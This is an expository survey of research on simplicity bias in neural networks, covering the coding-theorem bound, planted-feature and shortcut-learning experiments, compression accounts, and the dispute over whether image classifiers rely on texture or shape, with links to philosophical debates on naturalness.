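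The sampled probabilities lie below a ceiling that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived for a wide class of maps in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*:

P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

K(*f*) is the function's approximate description length in bits, measured here by its Lempel-Ziv complexity. *a* sets how steeply the ceiling falls as functions become more complex, and *b* moves the whole ceiling up or down. Both depend on the map and the complexity measure, but not on *f*. If *a* is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of 1,024.

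The bound is based on the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Given a network's design, a program can work out how often each function turns up and assign short code words to the frequent ones, as Morse code does for frequent letters. A function with probability 1/1,024 gets a code word of about 10 bits. The program can then print the function from a description of the design plus this code word, so the function's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about log₂(1/P(*f*)) plus the length of the description. Rearranging this gives the bound with *a* = 1 and *b* equal to the length of the description. That length is small, because the program only has to fill in the weights and evaluate the network on every input.

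Under the bound, a likely function must be simple, but a simple function may still be very unlikely. The bound also doesn't establish that a given map has any bias, and linear maps have none. Dingle and colleagues found that the formula fits maps as different as RNA folding and a model for pricing financial options, so this kind of bias is not unique to neural networks.

### Substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity

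No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so every experiment relies on a substitute. Lempel-Ziv compression misses some regularities, so it rates the digits of π as highly complex even though a short program can print them. The complexity it assigns also depends on the order in which the researchers list the inputs, which is not a feature of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge both points and call the question of when such approximations hold a "deep problem". They argue that their result doesn't depend on any one measure, because several show the same pattern.

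That is a fair defence of the claim that frequent functions are simple, but it doesn't show that networks favour low Kolmogorov complexity as such. Parity is a counterexample. A short program can compute it by counting the 1s in a string and checking whether the total is even. But Mingard (2025), in the thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, also measures functions by their shortest disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and" clauses such as "(first and not second) or (third and fourth)". The shortest such form for parity on seven bits has 64 clauses of seven terms each, the longest any seven-bit function needs.

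Mingard analyses a simplified network whose first-layer weights are all −1, 0 or 1, and proves an upper limit on the probability of parity. With 64 hidden units, the fewest that can compute parity, the limit is about 10⁻⁹⁸. A uniform draw would produce parity with probability 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so the architecture makes this easily described function at least 10⁵⁹ times less likely than a uniform draw would. Compressibility and normal-form length disagree for strings that repeat a pattern of 5 or 13 bits, which compress well but have long normal forms. Mingard considers the normal form the better guide for this network.

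The functions that turn up often are thus those that are simple to build from the network's own parts. The prior favors architecture-relative simplicity, which only partly overlaps with brevity in a general programming language.

### Weakening the bias

Simple functions dominate the prior, and trained networks generalise well on simple targets, but some other property of the networks might explain why they generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the simplicity bias.

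ReLU networks are unsuitable for such a test, because larger weights mostly rescale their output and change few of the yes-or-no answers. The researchers instead used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off for large totals. They gave a network ten layers of 40 units and drew the initial weights from bell curves with widths from 1 to 8. With narrow curves, such a network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and with wide curves it is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow.

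They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. Such a training set fits 2⁶⁴ functions, and a learner that picks among them at random scores no better than chance. The network with width 1 generalised well on simple targets. The network with width 8 did much worse on them and tended to settle on functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

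Surprisingly, the chaotic network still had a strong bias towards simplicity by one standard. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at width 8 the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as in a uniform draw. But this bias did not outweigh the much larger number of complex functions. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and the network is about as likely to produce a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 100. Measurements at width 1 came close to this.

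If the probability instead falls a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), a given function of complexity 20 is 2⁶⁴ times as likely as a given function of complexity 100. But there are 2⁸⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100, so the network is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as likely to produce one of them as one of complexity 20. Each simple function can therefore be more probable than each complex one, even in a network that almost always produces complex functions. Predicting how a network will generalise requires knowing how steep the bias is, as well as its direction.

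Mingard and colleagues saw the same trend in networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Errors on new images rose with the spread of the initial weights and with the number of layers. Corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, shrank the ordered network's advantage.

### Predicting what training finds

If training resembled drawing random weights until some set fits the data, we could predict the outcome from the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each function that fits the data would be proportional to its prior probability, P(*f*), and the probability of every other function would be zero.

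Mingard and colleagues used this to predict how complex the learned functions would be. A function that disagrees with the target on a fraction ε of all inputs fits *m* random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^*m*. With 64 examples, the probability is 27% for a function that is wrong on 2% of inputs and 0.1% for one that is wrong on 10%. At each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. They compared the result with 1,000 training runs, for three targets and for training sets of 32, 64 and 100 examples. The prediction reproduced the main trends in both the ordered and the chaotic network, including how the learned functions clustered around the target's complexity as the training set grew.

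Predicting which function a network will learn is harder than predicting how complex that function will be. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the harder prediction in 2018. They trained the seven-input network on 118 of its 128 inputs, which leaves 1,024 functions that fit, and compared how often training found each one with a Bayesian estimate of its probability. The two agreed closely, with some scatter. However, the researchers used modified training methods because ordinary gradient descent often failed to fit the data. The agreement also became much worse when they assumed smaller random weights.

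They also derived a limit on errors for real images. Let P(*U*) be the probability that random weights give the correct label to all *m* training images. If training samples evenly from the weights that fit, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected error ε on new images satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(*U*)) + ln(2*m*/δ)] / (*m* − 1)

For a network trained to sort 10,000 MNIST digits into two groups, the upper limit on the error was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%. These limits imply that a network with random weights would label all 10,000 digits correctly with a probability of very roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, and all 10,000 photographs with a probability of about 10⁻²⁸⁸⁰. Coin flips would do so with a probability of 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. The prior therefore fits both tasks better than chance, but by a far larger margin for digits than for photographs.

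Training can also move a network away from its initial prior. In Mingard's thesis, strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, made the simplified network favour short descriptions more than it did with its random starting weights.

### Changing the activation function

The strength of the bias depends on more than the initial weights. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared untrained networks with different components. They fed each network a regular grid of inputs and assessed the complexity of its outputs with three measures that mostly agreed: frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce the outputs, and Lempel-Ziv compression.

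Almost all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. The low frequencies that such networks learn first during training therefore already dominate before training starts. But networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions computed much more complex functions when they had more layers or larger weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the totals within a layer, both lowered complexity. Multiplying internal signals together, as transformers do, raised it. Adding units to each layer had no effect.

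Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, by fixing its first layer to a full set of sine waves. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network was useless on new inputs. A network can therefore learn its training data without a bias towards simplicity, but it needs some bias suited to the task to generalise.

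The bias before training predicted what networks learned. In one task, the network had to add whole numbers, take the remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4, and classify it as in the lower or upper half of its range. With smaller divisors, the answer alternates faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three divisors, but generalised only for 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three, provided the researchers scaled up the units' inputs more for smaller divisors.

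In another task, each image contained a handwritten digit and a coloured band, and both predicted the label. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour, and those biased towards intermediate complexity were the most accurate on the digit. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, showed similar effects. It generated fairly repetitive sequences, which became more complex when the researchers replaced its usual activation function with tanh or sine, and less complex with ReLU.

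*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* reports a search for the best activation function for each task. The program described each candidate function by its height at about 50 points. It trained a new network with the candidate, measured its errors on held-out data, adjusted the heights to reduce the errors, and repeated the process. The procedure did not reward either simplicity or complexity.

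In image classification, a search for activation functions that started from ReLU ended with a smooth variant close to one already in use, and accuracy barely improved. Learned activation functions helped more on tabular data, such as credit records and house prices, where one column may hold a category and the next a number. Ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees on such data. Across 16 datasets, networks with learned activation functions matched the trees, and they sometimes beat them when each column had its own learned function. The best level of complexity varied between datasets.

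The same method changed which features a network used. Each training image combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied on the digits and scored no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. An activation function optimised for the photographs shifted the network only partly towards them, and with enough further training it again relied mainly on the digits.

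Learned activation functions also nearly eliminated grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only after a long delay. On modular addition, networks with learned functions reached high accuracy on new examples about ten times as fast as ReLU networks. This suggests that the delay comes from a mismatch between the task and the usual simplicity bias. However, some of the networks with learned functions got worse with prolonged training, while the ReLU networks did not.

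### Does gradient descent add anything?

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weights that fit the training data perfectly, those that generalise well fill much more of the space than those that generalise badly. Gradient descent would then succeed because good solutions are easy to find. Later tests gave conflicting results. With at most 32 training examples, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until some fit the data, and found that these networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and a method from molecular physics, and found that typical solutions often did as well as trained ones or better.

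Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, the smallest of which has about 76,000 weights. Randomly chosen weights would almost never fit hundreds of labels, so they estimated the number of networks at each accuracy with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often, so it can reach rare ones. For the smallest design, the table gives the most typical test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly, and the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing pictures.

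| Training images | MNIST, typical fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's advantage shrank as the amount of data grew, though not in every comparison. For a deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. With 600 images, gradient descent still led by 5 to 14 points in all six combinations of network design and dataset. Networks with continuous weights that are trained on far more data may behave differently.

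Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a set of weights generalises well depends on the test data as well as the weights, so "good solutions" do not form a fixed region of weight space. In their view, simplicity bias gives good solutions a large volume when the target is simple.

P(*f*) seems to account for much of what networks learn from plentiful data, but with 30 examples gradient descent roughly doubled the accuracy of a typical fit. The feature a network learns from a handful of examples may therefore depend heavily on the training method.

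### Simple in terms of the inputs

Kolmogorov complexity might link a network's prior to naturalness, because it closely resembles the score that Dorr and Hawthorne suggested for definitions. If networks favour functions with short descriptions, and natural properties have short definitions, then ranking functions by the prior might give the same order as ranking properties by naturalness.

But Lewis's measure is the length of a description in terms of perfectly natural properties, whereas K(*f*) is the length of a description in terms of the network's inputs. As in the earlier examples, encoding grue in place of green would swap their probabilities, giving grue 1/12 and green 0, without changing the length of either definition in the vocabulary of physics.

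The bits in the seven-bit experiments do not stand for anything, so even the simplest function of them picks out no particular property. Zipf's law is even less informative here, because it describes how steeply probability falls with rank and would still hold if the functions swapped places in the ranking.

Mingard and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the success of neural networks in science, namely that the networks' biases must "recapitulate something deep about the structure of the natural world". The claim has some support, since a prior that labels MNIST digits correctly 10²³⁹⁰ times as often as coin flips must be related to how digits look. But people chose both the inputs and the architectures. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* points out that researchers arrived at the standard activation functions by trial and error, largely on image tasks, and these functions suit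 images much better than tabular data.

That history explains part of the match without appealing to natural properties. It doesn't explain all of it, since trial and error could only succeed if many image tasks had something in common that let a single bias work for them all. The common factor could be a natural division among objects or a fact about cameras and pixels. Changing the encoding and the architecture is one way to distinguish these possibilities. If a property stays simple for networks that receive quite different inputs, any one engineer's choices become a less plausible explanation.

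## Experiments with two features that fit the training data

Researchers can plant two features in a set of training data, each sufficient to predict the labels, and test which one a trained network relies on. They randomly shuffle one feature's values across the examples, so that it no longer predicts the labels, and leave the other feature unchanged. If the network's outputs don't change, it wasn't using the shuffled feature, and if its accuracy falls to chance, it was relying on that feature alone.

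### Lines against slabs

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate two classes using that feature alone. Its linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut at zero is enough. A slab feature arranges the classes in alternating bands along the number line, and separating five bands takes four cuts.

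Each example in one dataset consisted of 50 numbers: one linear feature and 49 slab features with five bands each. Any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly. Shah and colleagues trained three kinds of network on these data, and all of them used only the linear feature. Scrambling all 49 slab features at once did not change the networks' answers, while scrambling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. But when the researchers removed the linear feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks learned slab features and made no mistakes.

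The researchers also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one three-band slab and random noise. The weights attached to the slab barely move from their small starting values.

Another dataset used images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, as did the later experiment with learned activation functions. Images in one class paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other paired a 1 with a truck. The table gives each network's score for ranking images by class, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

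| Network | Nothing scrambled | Photograph scrambled | Digit scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

None of the four networks used the photographs, though GoogLeNet distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. At that accuracy, the photograph was still slightly less predictive than the digit, so the image test doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity.

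In a further test with slabs, Shah and colleagues paired a linear feature that could classify only 95% of examples correctly with seven-band slabs that could classify all of them. Networks of six sizes still relied on the linear feature, even after a search through 180 combinations of training settings. They classified 94% to 95% of new examples correctly, but only about 50% when the researchers scrambled the linear feature. They scored 98% or more on the training data, so they had memorised most of the examples that the linear feature misclassified instead of learning a slab.

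When both features predict the labels perfectly, gradient descent may explain the result. It changes the weights only in response to the remaining errors, so once a network has fitted the labels using the digit, little pushes it to learn the photograph. If so, the order of learning should matter, and to some extent it does. Shah and colleagues further trained a network that already relied on slabs, this time with a linear feature present, and it ended up using both.

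*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another way to make networks use the photograph. Training ran in rounds, and each round blocked changes to the weights along the main directions that earlier rounds had used. The networks first learned finer and finer patterns in the digits, and began to use the photographs only in late rounds. Swapping the photographs between classes then caused errors on 60% or more of the images, up from almost none. Muon, an optimiser that gives more weight to less prominent directions, did not have this effect by itself.

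### Availability against predictive power

Other things besides the number of cuts can make a feature easy for a network. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use "availability" for how easily a network can extract a feature, and "predictivity" for how often the feature indicates the correct label. They studied how the two trade off in shortcut features, which predict the labels in training but fail when conditions change.

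In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and the shortcut feature had the same predictivity or less. The researchers made the shortcut more available by scaling up its values before mixing both features into inputs of 100 numbers. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so the researchers counted only the reliance beyond that as bias.

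When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut's values were 64 times larger, networks relied on the shortcut too much, even though it was only 85% predictive. Adding layers increased the bias, which was much weaker in networks without nonlinear activation functions.

Hermann and colleagues explain this with the kernel that describes very wide networks. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features at any scale. For a two-layer ReLU network, they derive, using several approximations, that sensitivity is greater for the feature with the larger product of scale and μ, where μ is the distance of each class's average from zero in standard deviations. A feature with 90% predictivity has a μ of 1.282, and one with 85% has a μ of 1.036. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature when that feature's values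 are more than about 1.24 times as large (1.282/1.036). The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which may be tiny just above that ratio.

A feature's scale has nothing to do with its naturalness, since recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the number by 1,000 but leaves the property unchanged. Engineers usually rescale inputs to a common range, which removes differences caused by units, but they can't as easily standardise how much of a picture each object fills. Hermann and colleagues made images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, with both colours predicting the label. A network relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if that colour was less predictive than the square's.

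The researchers found similar effects in photographs. Networks trained to sort land birds from water birds relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and relied on it less when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed the background's colour. Other networks learned to predict which celebrity portraits were labelled "attractive". When smiling was correlated with that label in the training data, they relied on smiling more than an ideal classifier would. "Attractive" is an evaluative word, and these networks partly learned a different property from people's use of it, one that was easier to extract.

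### Important features that take up little activity

When two features both predict a single label, a network needs to learn only one of them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two unrelated features through separate outputs, so the task required both. Each input was 32 bits long. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. A four-layer network reported both with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

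The researchers then examined the last layer before the outputs, where the network needs only a weighted sum of the units' activity to answer either question. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer's activity, and the hard feature for about 5%. Because the easy feature accounts for about ten times as much variance, changing it moves the activity about three times as far (the square root of 10) as changing the hard one. The output for the hard feature can make up for this with larger weights, so its answers are no less reliable.

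Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used both signals by intervening on its activity. By adding or subtracting the pattern of activity associated with one feature, they could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answer about the other. Flipping the answer about the hard feature required a smaller change to the network's activity.

The amount of activity devoted to a feature is therefore a poor guide to its importance in this network. Principal component analysis, a common way to summarise activity, keeps the directions in which the activity varies most. When the researchers kept only the top two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a language model's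 activity into interpretable parts, are trained to reconstruct the activity with as little squared error as possible, so leaving out a feature with little variance adds little to the error.

Comparisons between networks can be misleading for the same reason. Two networks that both computed hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

A search for the strongest signal associated with a value term may find the wrong property. Suppose a language model represents rudeness more simply than harm, but its decisions depend equally on both. A researcher who looked for the strongest signal associated with the word "harmful" might find rudeness and conclude that the model had no representation of harm.

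Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance to two causes. Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so part of it comes from the order of learning. A network can also build a hard feature in several ways, which spreads its signal over different patterns of activity. When the researchers taught the hard feature first and counted all these patterns, the gap disappeared. The easier feature does not always dominate. Some image networks learned colour faster than shape but represented shape more strongly, so a strong signal is not a dependable sign of simplicity either.

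### Learning as compression

Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a feature that predicted the label 95% of the time, even though perfectly predictive features were available, but they might have switched with more data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to predict when a network will stop relying on a shortcut.

Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of *N* examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can first transmit a rule for predicting the labels, and then whatever information the receiver needs to correct the rule's predictions. This is called a two-part code, and its expected length is

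total bits = bits for the rule + *N* × average bits per label, given the rule

Given a rule that assigns probability *p* to the correct label, encoding that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is 1 bit when *p* is 1/2 and close to zero when *p* is near 1. Marty and colleagues hypothesize that a network trained on *N* examples learns the rule with the smallest total number of bits.

For example, imagine raters have labelled messages as harmful or harmless. A network could learn to check for insults or to assess what a message would lead its reader to do. Suppose the insult rule takes 10 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about each message's label, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy. The other rule takes 1,010 bits and leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty, which corresponds to almost 99% accuracy.

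| Messages | Insult rule, total bits | Consequence rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 1,020 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 1,110 |
| 2,500 | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| 10,000 | 5,010 | 2,010 |

The harder rule takes 1,000 more bits but saves 0.4 bits per message, so it uses fewer bits in total after 1,000/0.4 = 2,500 messages. With fewer messages, the hypothesis predicts that the network will check for insults. The same calculation would apply to other shortcuts, such as learning what a grader tends to approve of.

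Marty and colleagues measure the difficulty of a rule by how much data a network needs to learn it. They train the network on growing amounts of data and add up the extra bits it uses on each new label, beyond what it would need once it had learned the rule. A network that guesses on its first 20 messages, at 1 bit each, and then settles at 0.5 bits per message has used 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10 extra bits. To reach 1,010 extra bits on the harder rule, it would have to guess on about 1,122 messages before settling at 0.1 bits per message.

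The number of bits needed to learn a rule therefore depends on the learner, as Marty and colleagues point out. They suggest that a network already trained on varied data can learn complex rules with fewer bits. If such training reduced the number for the consequence rule to 210 bits, the switch would come after 500 messages.

This calculation resembles Lewis's toy balance between use and eligibility, except that the relative weight of the two is fixed, because fit and length are both measured in bits. Fit therefore counts for more as cases accumulate. But length depends on the learner, so it is not a measure of naturalness.

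### Colours, digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. They coloured the digits red or green, and in some versions added a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels along the right-hand edge.

In one version, the digit's shape always predicted the label and its colour predicted it 75% of the time. Colour was easy to learn but left 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. As the hypothesis predicts, networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more.

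In another version, 15% of the labels did not match the digit, so a network that read every digit perfectly would still have 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. Colour alone was useless, because red went with "5 or more" in half of the images and with "less than 5" in the other half. Each half had its own set of 50 random watermarks, so a network that memorised all 100 could tell which half an image belonged to and then predict its label from the colour every time. The networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data, and switched to the watermark when they had enough data for memorising to be worthwhile.

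The researchers measured the complexity of each rule separately, by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative, and used these measurements to predict the switch in data where the features competed. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all their settings. The switch came earlier when the colour was less reliable and later when the banks of watermarks were larger. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change because it covers only rules that use a single kind of feature.

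This is good evidence for the account in networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, the only size the researchers tested. The account takes the complexity of each feature as given, so it doesn't explain why colour is simpler for a network than shape. The watermark result also counts against any simple link between what networks learn and what is natural. Membership of a list of 50 random patterns is far less natural than the shape of a digit on any plausible ranking, yet a network with enough data relied on membership because it predicted the labels better.

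The account also assumes that training continues until the network finds the simplest rule, but in practice it may stop sooner. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks to compute the parity of a hidden half of their input bits. After 10,000 training steps on an 18-bit parity, transformers given 8,000 examples got 76% of new examples right, while those given 80,000 got 50% and had not fitted their training data. After 100,000 steps, transformers given the larger dataset reached perfect accuracy.

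Paren also combined two parities that differed in size and reliability. With at least 80,000 examples, both transformers and plain layered networks learned to use the better one in every case, which fits the compression account. In a harder test, Paren combined one perfectly reliable parity with five small ones that were right only 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both types of network usually failed to use the reliable parity if it had ten or more bits.

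Transformers did better than plain networks with unreliable labels but worse with large parities. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights, so their design may not be the only cause of these differences. In *Trapped by simplicity*, the typical transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at learning some majority functions from moderately corrupted bits.

### Who chose the options

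Planting features gives researchers evidence they cannot get by sampling random networks. Because scrambling changes only one feature, it can show that the network's answers causally depend on one known feature and not on another. Researchers can also change a feature's scale or reliability and measure how much the network's preference changes.

But the experimenters chose which two features the network could learn. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers used partly artificial data because the field has no general and rigorous definition of a feature. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field also has no agreed definition of a shortcut, and calling a feature a shortcut requires comparing it with another feature. Experimenters also choose the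 measure of simplicity. Paren lists seven measures in this literature and expects them to agree closely except on specially constructed functions, which most of these experiments use.

Most of the planted features are properties that people already have words for, such as colours, digits and trucks. A network's preference for digits over trucks is no evidence that it would prefer either one to a gerrymandered property that the experiments didn't include. Slabs come closest to such a property, since each class occupies several separate bands. The networks did avoid them, but the slabs' disadvantage depends on the encoding, as grue's did. If the experimenters had renumbered the bands so that those of each class were adjacent, one cut would have separated the classes.

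Even when the experimenter has clear candidate features in mind, the network may have learned a different one. A 1 usually has ink at its centre and a 0 usually doesn't, so a network could classify most of Shah and colleagues' images by checking a few pixels at the centre of the digit. Scrambling the whole digit would give the same result whether the network had learned the shapes of the digits or the darkness of that patch. The second possibility is serious because Shah and colleagues ruined DenseNet121's performance by adding the same faint pattern to every image, and that pattern changed only a few pixels of the digit.

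## Tests of what trained image classifiers rely on

The planted-feature experiments used purpose-built datasets. A network trained on ordinary photographs can use far more features, and nobody has a complete list of them. To find out which ones it uses, researchers alter images and record how the trained network's classifications change. The results depend a good deal on how they alter the images, and the dispute over shape and texture is the best example.

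### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The networks had been trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The researchers used a program that repaints one image in the style of another to give a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% and had no kind of cat among its top three answers.

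The full test had 1,280 such images, which combined the shapes in 160 photographs with 48 textures. The images covered 16 everyday categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then picked a category. The researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated what share matched each.

| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
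|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

One possible reason is that ImageNet photographs can be classified without using shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's outline, still ranked the right class among its top five for 70% of them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore redid all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which mostly preserves shape but makes texture useless for predicting the class. The restricted network ranked the right class among its top five for only 10% of these images.

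A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified 81% of the conflict images by shape, compared with 22% for one trained on the original images. It was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images. Both networks had the same architecture, so architecture alone can't explain the preference for texture.

### Shortcuts and pneumonia

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treat reliance on texture as one of many shortcuts. They define a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and works on new data from the same source, the kind engineers usually test a network on, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule also works on data that differ in this way.

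Their simplest example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the locations and did no better than chance once the researchers moved the shapes around. Its rule has the same form as grue, because the answer depends on whether two facts match (top with right, or bottom with left). Yet this rule was easier for the network to learn than shape, which is hard to compute from raw pixels. A convolutional network, which treats every position alike, could not have used this shortcut.

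The definition of a shortcut depends on what people intended, which the researchers say is in the eye of the beholder. A shortcut feature therefore need not be an unnatural property. Location, for example, is a legitimate property but the wrong one for the task.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The network scored 0.931 at ranking new scans from these two systems by their likelihood of showing pneumonia, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana.

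Ranking the scans from the first two systems by hospital system alone would score 0.861. The researchers trained another network to recognise the hospital system, and it was right for more than 99.9% of these scans. They also built training sets in which the two systems had equal or very unequal rates of pneumonia. Unequal rates raised the pneumonia network's score on new scans from the same systems, but not on scans from Indiana.

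The pneumonia network seems to have been moderately good at detecting pneumonia and excellent at recognising hospitals. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each system's scans separately, so that recognising the hospital gave no advantage, it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Its score in Indiana was about as good, but that figure is imprecise because only 39 of the scans there showed pneumonia. Its combined score made it look much better at detecting pneumonia than it was. Still, Geirhos and colleagues go too far when, in their account of shortcuts, they describe it as succeeding "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

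### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) gave their reply to the texture finding nearly the same title, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They describe three faults in the test with conflicting cues:

- Repainting transfers more than texture. Colours and pieces of outline come with it, so an image with a "chair" texture can contain recognisable parts of chairs.
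- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the image than the shape does. Hermann and colleagues' circles and squares had already shown that networks can rely too much on whatever covers more pixels.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured the remaining accuracy. To remove global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which keeps many parts of the object intact but scrambles their arrangement. To remove local shape, they used a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified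 the same photographs into 16 categories, and this time the people chose from written names. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Viewer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
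| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy after a 6-by-6 shuffle. Each piece keeps its texture, so a network that classified mainly by texture should have lost little. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape. Modern training, with longer schedules and more varied distortions of the training images, greatly reduced this dependence in the same architecture, but it doesn't do so in every design, as EfficientNet's 24% shows.

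The columns are not quite comparable because, by the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The network might have lost more than 20% of its accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. However, a blur that left only 35% of the texture gave broadly similar results in further tests, which eases this concern.

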